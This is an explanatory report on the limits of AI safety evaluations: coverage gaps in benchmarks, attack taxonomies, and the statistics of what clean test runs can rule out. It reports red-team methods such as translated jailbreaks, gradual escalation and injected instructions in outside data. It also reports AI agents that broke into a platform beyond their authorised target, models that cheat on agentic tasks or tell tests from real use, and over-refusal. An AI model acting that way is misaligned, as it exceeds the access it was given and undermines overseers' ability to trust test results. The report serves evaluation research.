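# Do AI evaluation suites catch large-scale and compound threats?

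## What an evaluation suite tests, and how a threat can exceed it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and what harm it might cause. Developers do much of this testing themselves, before and after they release a model (the trained program behind a chatbot, for example). Government institutes and independent firms do some of the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model.

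The tests are small compared with the use that follows them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used sets of test items, the largest of which held 2,100 by Kaur's count. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Test writers must also choose in advance which dangers to look for, so their tests lean towards dangers they already know. Whether such tests would catch something larger or less familiar became a pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

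### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation suite | A fixed collection of tests, with scoring rules, that people use to judge what an AI system can or will do | The full list of checks in a car's annual inspection |
| Benchmark | A standardised test, usually with a numerical score, for comparing systems on the same tasks | An exam that every pupil in a country sits |
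| Red-team exercise | A search by people or programs for inputs or situations that make a system fail | A shop owner pays someone to try to steal from the shop |
| Threat model | A stated account of who or what could cause harm, by which route and with what resources | "A burglar with a crowbar could come through the back window while we are away" |
| Trial | One independent run of a test | One toss of a coin |
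| Harm rate | The probability that one trial produces the harmful behaviour, under a given test procedure and scoring rule | One carton of eggs in fifty arrives with a breakage |
| Agent | An AI model that works through many steps with tools, such as a browser or a command line | A program that reads a traveller's email, compares flights and books one |
| Safeguard | A protective measure that should stop an AI system from causing harm | A childproof cap on a medicine bottle |

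A harm rate describes a model under one particular test. Kaur stresses that it changes with the attack method, the scoring rule and the threat model, even when the tested model stays the same. For example, two scorers will report different rates from identical answers if only one counts borderline answers as harmful.

Testers also need to say what they count as one trial. Suppose an expert sends a model a hundred messages, basing each one on the last reply. Kaur would count this as one trial, because the messages depend on one another; a second trial would mean starting again from scratch. The choice of unit also matters in Anthropic's published account of Claude 2, an early chatbot. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and recorded a harmful response for four of them. But they sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic did not publish how many of those responses were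 harmful. A user receives responses one at a time, so describing a user's risk would require that number.

### Where red teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that Prussian army officers played in the early 19th century, with blue pieces for their own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations for the government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who acted as attackers against classified systems and reported the weak points. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted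 the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Red-teaming became vaguer as it moved into AI. A computer-security red team usually tries to break into a definite target. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found after a workshop with industry, academia and government that AI testers had no agreed best practices and often used "red-teaming" for any attempt to learn what a model can do. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built, whereas military red teams challenged the assumptions of a plan while others could still change it.

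How testers divide their time also affects what they find. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* compares two ways to spend fifty hours on testing. Fifty people can each spend an hour on many types of attack, or five experts can each spend ten hours on a single type. The fifty people give better coverage, meaning they test a larger share of a stated set of threats, while the five experts produce attacks hard enough to tell strong models apart. The chapter recommends a written specification that sets the categories of attack, the minimum number of tests in each, their spread of difficulty and the scoring rules. Without one, nobody can work out afterwards what share of the possible attacks the testers tried.

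### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

Evaluation suites test a model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Safeguard tests measure how often an attacker gets past the model's protections.

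The testing company Gray Swan publishes results on both safeguards and propensities. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in late 2026. In its safeguard results, an attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding in one attempt against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. On a separate propensity benchmark of 25 scenarios, the same model, working as an agent, cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not leak into training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

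When a capability test has gaps, the model may be able to do more than its score shows. These gaps arise partly because testers often cannot run the dangerous task itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a biological weapon. Testers cannot let an amateur try to build one with a model's help, so they check whether the model helps a person pass a multiple-choice test on the process. Better prompts or better software around the model might also draw out skills that the first testers missed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating capability scores as lower bounds and leaving a margin of safety above them.

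A gap in propensity testing means that the model may behave badly in a situation that testers never set up. Capability scores do little to reveal such gaps. *PropensityBench* (2025), a study of how models with access to dangerous tools act under pressure, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing both capabilities and propensities, since capabilities determine what harm is possible and propensities affect how likely it is. It adds that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

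If a safeguard test misses a way around the safeguards, someone who finds it may still be able to reach whatever the model knows. CSET suggests testing the model both with and without its safeguards, so that testers can see how much of a good result is due to the safeguards.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains why scores for knowledge, refusals and severity cannot stand in for one another. A model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them, so a test of knowledge alone overstates the risk. Testing only refusals understates it, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the few it answers. Severity scores cover only the requests that the model answered. The three scores also use different units, so adding them into one danger score would be meaningless. A high refusal score can also hide the harm of refusing too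 much. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's example of a model that declines every question about suicide, which would do well on a refusal test but fail a person in crisis.

### Five ways a threat can exceed a suite

Tarn Cottages, an invented company, rents out holiday homes. Its AI agent answers guests, changes bookings, pays refunds and sends door codes. The company's greatest fear is that a stranger will get the code to a house. Before launch, staff run 520 trials, each a single message in English from someone posing as a guest. They test the booking and messaging tools separately, and their longest task would take a clerk twenty minutes. They find no failures.

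A real threat could still exceed this suite if no test covers it, if it is too rare to appear in the number of trials run, if it takes longer than the longest task, if staff tested its parts only separately, or if it depends on many agents.

All the tests at Tarn Cottages are in English, so the suite doesn't cover an impostor who writes in Swahili. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small experiment on a freely available model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 when the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The exact rates deserve little weight, since the samples were small and a second model scored the answers without a check by native speakers. Still, an English-only test would have shown no problem. Gaikwad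 calls the gap between the users a test is designed around and the people who actually use the system the "threat-model coverage gap", and argues that automated attackers cannot close it, because searching a fixed list harder doesn't reveal what is missing from the list. OpenAI has acknowledged a related limit. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that the company builds its fixed tests around safety problems it already knows, and that it wants models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test".

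Now suppose the assistant gives a code to the wrong person in one conversation out of 10,000, both in testing and in use. Staff wrote the right test but ran it too few times. By Kaur's figures, a system with that harm rate has about a 95% chance of completing 520 trials without a failure. If Tarn Cottages then handles 200,000 conversations in a season, it should expect the assistant to give about 20 codes to the wrong people.

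Every trial in the suite ended after one message, but a patient impostor may write to the assistant for three weeks, starting with harmless questions, before asking for anything that matters. Anthropic criticised single-message tests in a research paper of 13 November 2026, and Ryan quotes its warning that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model may answer the first message well and go wrong by the fifth. Length also matters when nobody is attacking. If a flood closes forty cottages and the assistant spends days rebooking the guests, it has far more opportunity to build on an early mistake than in a twenty-minute task. Bengio and colleagues list recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things AI systems still do poorly.

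Parts that pass on their own can fail in combination. The booking tool shows anyone which nights a house is empty, as intended. The messaging tool gives people with a reservation the location of the key safe. Staff approved both tools, but anyone who makes a cheap reservation can use them together to learn where the key is and when nobody will be home. CSET describes the same problem in apps that pass data between a language model and other online services, such as a search engine: testing the model alone will not reveal weaknesses that come from the exchange.

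In August the company runs 300 copies of the assistant, which leave notes for one another. One copy wrongly records that a certain booking reference proves a guest's identity. The others read the note and act on it, and by evening the error has spread to every cottage the company manages. Staff had tested only one copy at a time, without notes from other copies. Agents in a group can adapt to each other's behaviour, and testing a single agent more thoroughly does not reveal this.

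These shortfalls need different fixes. Another 5,000 English messages would help Tarn Cottages with the rare failure but not the others. Translating the suite into Swahili would help with the Swahili speaker but leave the three-week conversation untested. A single threat can also exceed a suite in several ways at once, for example when many agents work together for days on something no test writer thought of.

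### Why "no failure found" does not mean "safe"

"We found no failure" is a statement about a test that has finished. "The assistant is safe" is a prediction about conversations that have yet to take place. Kaur sets three conditions for getting from one to the other:

- there are enough trials to tell a real difference from chance;
- the test inputs resemble real use;
- the results hold beyond the exact items tested, so that a pass is evidence of safe behaviour in general and not just of having learned to pass.

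More trials cannot make up for unrepresentative ones. In principle, a model could behave perfectly in every trial and badly on nearly everything it meets in use, if the test left out those kinds of input. To see how closely real tests match real use, Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' messages to use instead.

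There is clearer evidence that results may not hold beyond the items tested. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rewording of a harmful request got past a model's safety training. They also describe a study in which models that developers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores still stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

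Bengio and colleagues state that a red-team exercise that identifies no risks does not imply that the risks are low. Red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and the outcome can change with who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they make. CSET notes that an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. For Tarn Cottages, this means that 520 refusals do not rule out a leaked door code.

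Clean results have some value, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to denying it. If a failure is common enough that testers should have seen it several times, its absence is evidence. Tarn Cottages can fairly say that its assistant gave away no codes in response to 520 single messages in English, and that frequent leaks in response to messages like those are unlikely. Its tests don't support any claim about guests who write in Swahili, or about what 300 copies of the assistant will do in August.

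## How suites are built from lists of threats, and what the lists leave out

Staff at Tarn Cottages left Swahili out of the tests without meaning to. They began with a threat they could picture, a stranger asking for a door code, and wrote messages to match it. Professional test designers work in much the same order. They describe a threat, pick a harmful scenario, choose proxy tasks to stand in for it, fix a test procedure, write a scoring rule and set a threshold at which the score should change a decision. Something can be left out at each step, and the later steps won't restore it.

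### From a threat model to a decision

In April 2026, Anthropic described one such test, an uplift trial, in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to explain its tests and safeguards. An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it.

The threat model concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use a model to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic concentrates on the risks with the largest consequences, so its tests mostly leave out smaller attacks. This trial covered one part of the threat, working out how to produce a known virus that is hard to make. Other tests in the card covered other parts, such as getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders.

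Participants in the trial wrote a laboratory protocol as a proxy for making a virus, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing and doing. Unlike the people in the threat model, the participants were biologists with PhD-level training. A biologist may catch a mistake that a beginner would follow, but a beginner may have more to gain from the help. The results don't show which effect is larger.

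In the test, twelve people used a version of the model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. Ten others used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours, spread over three days. The test therefore doesn't cover a group willing to spend a year on the problem.

Graders scored each protocol against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. An error that takes a year to fix counts the same as one that takes an afternoon.

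Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the result fell well short of that. But a group average can obscure one participant's success. If one of the twelve had written a flawless protocol and the rest had averaged 4.3 critical failures, the group's average would still have been 3.9. In fact, the best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic's rule for a different trial in the same card avoided this weakness, because one credible plan from one participant would have been enough to meet it.

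Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to probe the model, and said in advance that a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 would be a meaningful signal of capability under the same threat model. The median was 2, so this test reached its threshold, while the protocol trial missed its own by a wide margin. Someone who read only the protocol trial would have been more reassured. Despite the mixed results, Anthropic applied its safeguards for this threat.

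The tests also change from one model to the next. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological and chemical risk, because it judged the model no more capable than the earlier Claude Mythos 5. It warned that such tests may not capture the risk from general improvements in a model's usefulness for research. A small extra experiment gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and another delivered nothing, although the two models had similar scores on the automated tests. The automated tests missed a weakness in this case, but they can just as easily miss a strength.

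Thresholds can also change. In April, a model would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" certain threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, many models already did so simply by making people more productive. By September 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had reworded the threshold to require that the model substitute for scarce human experts. The April card and this one both report that the model did not cross the threshold, but the two results are based on different criteria.

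### An audit of attacks and benchmarks

Anthropic's trial examined one threat in depth. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) asked how many kinds of attack the main public benchmarks test. All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company with a commercial interest in finding gaps, but they have released their data and code so others can check the work.

The team began with 932 research papers from 2023 to mid-2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, extracted every named attack on a model in use, leaving out attacks on its training. The team merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, because researchers often give existing attacks new names. One well-known attack appeared under 29 names.

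The team sorted the groups into a list of 507 attack types. The papers contained examples of 401, and the team added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about threats. They placed each type in a grid by the attacker's goal and the layer of defence the attack gets around. The numbers below are counts of attack types, and "tested" marks the cells that three main benchmarks cover.

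| Attacker's target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion and deception | Disguised text | Images, audio or video | Instructions in outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78, partly tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, partly tested | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools and actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
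| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench covers the four tested cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents that read hostile instructions in outside data, both cover the other two tested cells. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. Because InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same cells, Iyer and colleagues' description of the three benchmarks as having no overlapping cells is true only between HarmBench and the other two. Three further benchmarks added no new cells.

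Nothing in the bottom row has a test. Published attacks of this type have made models produce up to 46 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that operators pay to process) while still answering correctly. A benchmark that scores only the content of answers would record no failure. The scoring rule has to measure cost and delay to catch these attacks, so adding more prompts wouldn't help.

The authors placed the benchmarks on the grid by hand. They read each benchmark's documentation, matched its attack methods to types on the list and looked up the cells for those types. They counted five or more methods, or a dedicated set of tests, as full coverage, and one to four methods as partial. The placement of the attack types themselves is less certain. The technique for 333 of them followed from their place in the classification, and the authors assigned the other 174 one by one.

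Gemini did most of the matching of attacks to types. Human experts judged 92% of a sample of 200 matches correct. When two experts classified 115 attacks separately, they chose the same cell 86% of the time. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini about the attacker's target in 94.5% of cases but about the exact cell in only 80.5%. The rows, which show the target, are therefore more reliable than the columns, and the empty bottom row is a more reliable finding than any single empty cell.

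The six benchmarks are also a small part of what exists, and Iyer and colleagues did not audit the private suites that AI companies use. They call their result a lower bound on the gap, but for the field as a whole it is closer to an upper bound, because including private suites could reduce the number of empty cells but not increase it.

### Known risks and familiar users

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 public safety benchmarks and classifies them by how well people understood each risk before testing. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, such as biased answers to a set of templates. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people expect but don't fully understand. Five test problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treat as safety issues, such as how a model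 performs on data unlike its training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

The 81% is less damning than it sounds, because a repeatable test needs a definite target and known risks do hurt people. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks list the risks they leave out, which is more worrying, because a buyer who sees a good score on one of the others can't easily tell which risks it didn't test. Yu and colleagues also found that 143 benchmarks use a single isolated exchange with the model, and that 166 rely mainly on pass-or-fail scoring, which counts a mild lapse the same as a disastrous one.

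Who writes the list affects what is on it. Gaikwad compares the resulting gap between expected and actual users, called the threat-model coverage gap, with older failures in cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson studied fraud against cash machines and found that almost none of it came from broken mathematics. Thieves had exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. The calibration was sound for the people in the sample, but a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

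Developers can learn from incidents after release and add the threats they missed. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so developers may never hear of harms that this news doesn't cover.

Gaikwad's own experiment with translated requests supports only part of this argument. Because the requests came from an existing list, the experiment found known harms in new languages but no new kind of harm. A person thought of adding languages, and software did the remaining work. Gaikwad says it would count against the theory if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do, but the experiment did not test this.

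Developers could also recruit testers from outside. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that company red teams tend to favour the company's own categories of harm over those that users might name. They describe three public exercises from late 2024, including one that enrolled 457 people in the United States and another that covered nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Recruiting widely does not by itself lengthen the list of threats. In the American exercise, the organisers had already fixed three scenarios, including one in which testers tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. In a smaller follow-up exercise, which came closer to addressing this problem, organisers asked participants both to attack the models and to judge whether the list of risks was useful.

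### What a coverage percentage counts

Coverage depends on what goes into the list and how people count it. The benchmarks in Iyer and colleagues' audit cover 25% of the grid's cells, or 17% if the two partly tested cells are counted as untested. If each of the 507 attack types counts equally, coverage rises to about 80%, because most published attacks fall into cells that the benchmarks already test. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, arguing that the number of attack types reflects what researchers like to study. That is a fair point, but how to divide the grid into cells is also a choice, and merging a few columns would raise the percentage without any new tests.

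Coverage figures differ between lists. Yu and colleagues discuss AIR 2024, a benchmark with a list drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The most complete of three earlier benchmarks covered 71% of AIR 2024's detailed categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports full coverage with an automated attacker, but its list has only six categories. It also counts a category as covered only if the attacker finds a failure in it, so a model with no weakness in some category would lower the coverage, however thoroughly it was tested.

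None of these figures includes threats that are missing from the list. For example, after searching 932 papers, the audit team placed no attack types in the grid's cell for stealing information through instructions in outside data. The InjecAgent benchmark already had 544 test cases for that threat.

Two other checks suggest that the list is incomplete. An independent survey cited 26 papers within the audit's scope, but the collection included only 8 of them, although Iyer and colleagues say the techniques in the other 18 reached their list through later papers. An expert also checked 13 papers by hand and found that Gemini had identified 76 of the 85 attacks in them, missing nine lesser-known ones. The list mainly covers single attacks, and including combinations would make it far longer.

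### Estimating what nobody has found yet

No one can count the threats that nobody has thought of. But testers can sometimes estimate how often they should expect to meet something new. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. In the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is about

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of findings

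Suppose Tarn Cottages hires testers who report 200 failures of its assistant. Staff sort them into kinds, such as "gave a code to someone who claimed to be a cleaner" or "refunded the same booking twice". Twelve of the kinds have turned up only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a kind the staff have never seen is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

This works because the next report should be much like one picked at random from the 200, provided that the testers carry on as before. A report would have surprised someone who had read the other 199 only if no other report was of the same kind. That is true of 12 reports, so a report picked at random would have been a surprise 6% of the time.

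The 6% estimate is approximate. A repeat of the exercise could easily turn up eight or sixteen kinds seen once, which would put the estimate at 4% or 8%. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds remain or how bad they are. The 6% could be a single fairly common failure or hundreds of very rare ones, and one of them might open every door in the valley.

Ecologists use the same method to judge how many species a survey has missed. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a tool feeds a program a huge number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The paper treats each input as a trapped animal whose species is the behaviour it triggers, such as the part of the code that runs. If a million inputs have triggered 50 behaviours exactly once each, the chance that the next input triggers a new one is about 50 in a million. Where an undiscovered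 bug would show up as new behaviour, the chance that the next input triggers one is no higher than that.

Good testers learn from earlier tests, which makes the remaining risk harder to estimate. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build on them, so their later inputs differ from their earlier ones. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the ordinary estimates are then substantially too low. An engineer who relied on them could stop testing far too early. Human red teams probably face the same problem, because they follow up whatever worked last time.

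In work on language models, the Good-Turing estimate has instead been used to explain why models invent facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala tied the rate of invention, for facts that follow no pattern, to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Iyer and colleagues' audit reports that about 18% of attack mentions were new. They counted an attack as new when a paper presented it as its own invention, and researchers tend to write papers when they have something new to present. The figure is therefore not a Good-Turing estimate of undiscovered attacks, although it resembles one.

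Making a real estimate from red-team findings would first require deciding what counts as a separate kind. Counting the attack with 29 names as 29 kinds would have made the estimate too high, because many of those kinds would have appeared only once. Grouping different attacks into one kind makes the estimate too low. One type in the audit's list, small alterations to images, included 126 different attacks. The findings would also have to come from a population similar to the one of interest. If the testers at Tarn Cottages wrote only in English, their 6% is the chance of a surprise in English and can't be applied to Swahili.

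### The case for testing fewer threats

Wide coverage may not be worth the loss of depth. The three groups in Anthropic's protocol trial had up to 448 hours of work in total, not counting grading. Spread evenly over the audit's 24 cells, that would be less than 19 hours per cell. This is too short for a serious trial of weapons uplift, and a few prompts about it would show very little. If a handful of threats could kill thousands of people while the rest would cost money or cause embarrassment, it makes sense to test that handful properly. Anthropic gives a similar reason for choosing long, multi-step tasks over single questions.

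Iyer and colleagues would answer that a company facing attacks that run up its computing bill is not protected by a thorough test for a different threat. Testing only the worst threats is also a problem because someone has to rank the threats first, and a threat missing from the list cannot be ranked.

Much of the dispute goes away if small tests are used only to find common failures. A few dozen trials can easily show that a failure is common, but they can't show that it is rare, and the number of trials each threat needs has to be calculated separately. Gaikwad's experiment ran in about two hours on a laptop and still exposed the failures outside English. A developer can use a small test in each cell to decide where to spend the 448 hours, but a clean result from one is a poor reason to drop that cell from the list.

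## How rare a failure a clean result can rule out

A short calculation shows which harm rates the 520 clean trials at Tarn Cottages can rule out.

### The chance of a clean result

Suppose the assistant gives a door code to the wrong person in 1 conversation out of 1,000. A single trial then has a 99.9% chance of coming out clean. If the trials are independent, the chance that two come out clean is 0.999 × 0.999, and the chance that all 520 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 520 times, or about 59%. For a harm rate p and n independent trials:

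chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

An assistant that would leak about 200 codes in a season of 200,000 conversations will therefore probably pass the test. An assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass only about 0.5% of the time.

Staff don't know the true harm rate, so they have to work backwards to find which rates would make a clean result unlikely. Statisticians usually take "unlikely" to mean a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, which is called the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of 520 clean trials would be less than 5%.

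The "rule of three" is a shortcut to the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The equation becomes np ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about

3 ÷ n

For 520 trials, this gives a failure rate of 1 in 173, almost the same as the exact answer. A clean test rules out failure rates at which testers would expect to see about three or more failures.

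At a rate of 1 in 174, the assistant would leak about 1,150 codes in a season. To lower the bound to one code a season, staff would need 600,000 clean trials, three times the number of conversations in a season.

The 95% means that testers who always calculate their bounds this way will set them too low at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below a particular bound, because that chance also depends on how much reason staff had to trust the assistant before they tested it.

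### What a published zero leaves open

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in a 1983 article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of side effects, recommends the rule but warns against concluding from zero recorded cases that a treatment is harmless. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same check matters in AI testing, because if a scoring program detects only half of the harmful answers, 520 trials count as only 260, and the upper bound doubles to about 1 in 87.

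In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero on the failure rate whenever testers observe no harm. A model that never fails and one that fails once in 200 runs could both produce the same clean result, so it is a poor way to compare two good models.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after extra training in secure coding. The model had to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the tokens. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that it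 had.

The same calculation applies to published results that report no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model in 2,800 runs, which puts the upper bound at about 1 in 930. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and the new GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The improvement on that test is clearly real, but the upper bound on the new model's failure rate depends on the number of runs. It would be about 6% after 50 runs with no failures, and 0.3% after 1,000.

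Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, did not find it encouraging to see specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to about zero, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. More runs of the same test would not address his concern, because the bound applies only to the behaviour and the kind of task tested. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

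### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Suppose the assistant's rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The chance of 520 clean trials is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should multiply the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability only from 50% to 44%.

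The same clean result is far more informative if the choice is between failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. It would occur 0.5% of the time at the higher rate and 7.4% of the time at the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%.

For a small harm rate p, the likelihood ratio is close to e^(−np/2). To divide the odds on the higher rate by a factor F, testers therefore need about 2 × ln(F) ÷ p clean trials. Each tenfold fall in the harm rate multiplies the number of trials by ten, as Kaur's exact figures show:

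| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur's two theorems follow from the same formula. Testers first choose the factor F that they want and the largest number of trials they can afford, N. The boundary is then a harm rate of about

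2 × ln(F) ÷ N

The first theorem shows that for failures above this boundary rate, testers can run enough trials to get the chosen amount of evidence if every trial is clean, and they can calculate how many they need before they start. The second theorem shows that for failures below the boundary, they can't run enough independent trials, however varied the prompts. If testers can run 100,000 trials and only want to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000.

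The factor F should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator should want the odds divided by 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the rate in question is 1 in 100, and over 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000, as the table's last row shows.

Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 trials, but the number testers can run varies widely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected more than three million answers from each of five small models. A test that takes 16 hours of a person's time, like Anthropic's protocol trial, might stop at 30 trials. The boundary for halving the odds would then be about 1 in 22.

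The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it, but its conclusions about real models depend on harm rates that can't be derived mathematically. Nobody knows the true rates for catastrophic harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm falls below the boundary. If one does, Kaur argues, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

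Testers can also count a more common event, whose rate may be above the boundary. Staff at Tarn Cottages could count every time the assistant looks up a door code for someone whose identity it hasn't checked, even if it never sends the code. They would then need separate evidence of how often such a lookup ends in a leak.

### One failure against a clean result

Suppose the failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, with equal probability. One failure in the 520 trials would then be stronger evidence than a clean result, because it would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%, whereas a clean result would lower it to 44%.

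One failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the higher of the two rates is about 0.69 ÷ n, which is 1 in 750 for 520 trials. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and the gap grows quickly as the rate falls. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, one failure raises the probability that it is the true rate to about 67%, but a clean result leaves that probability at 49.9%.

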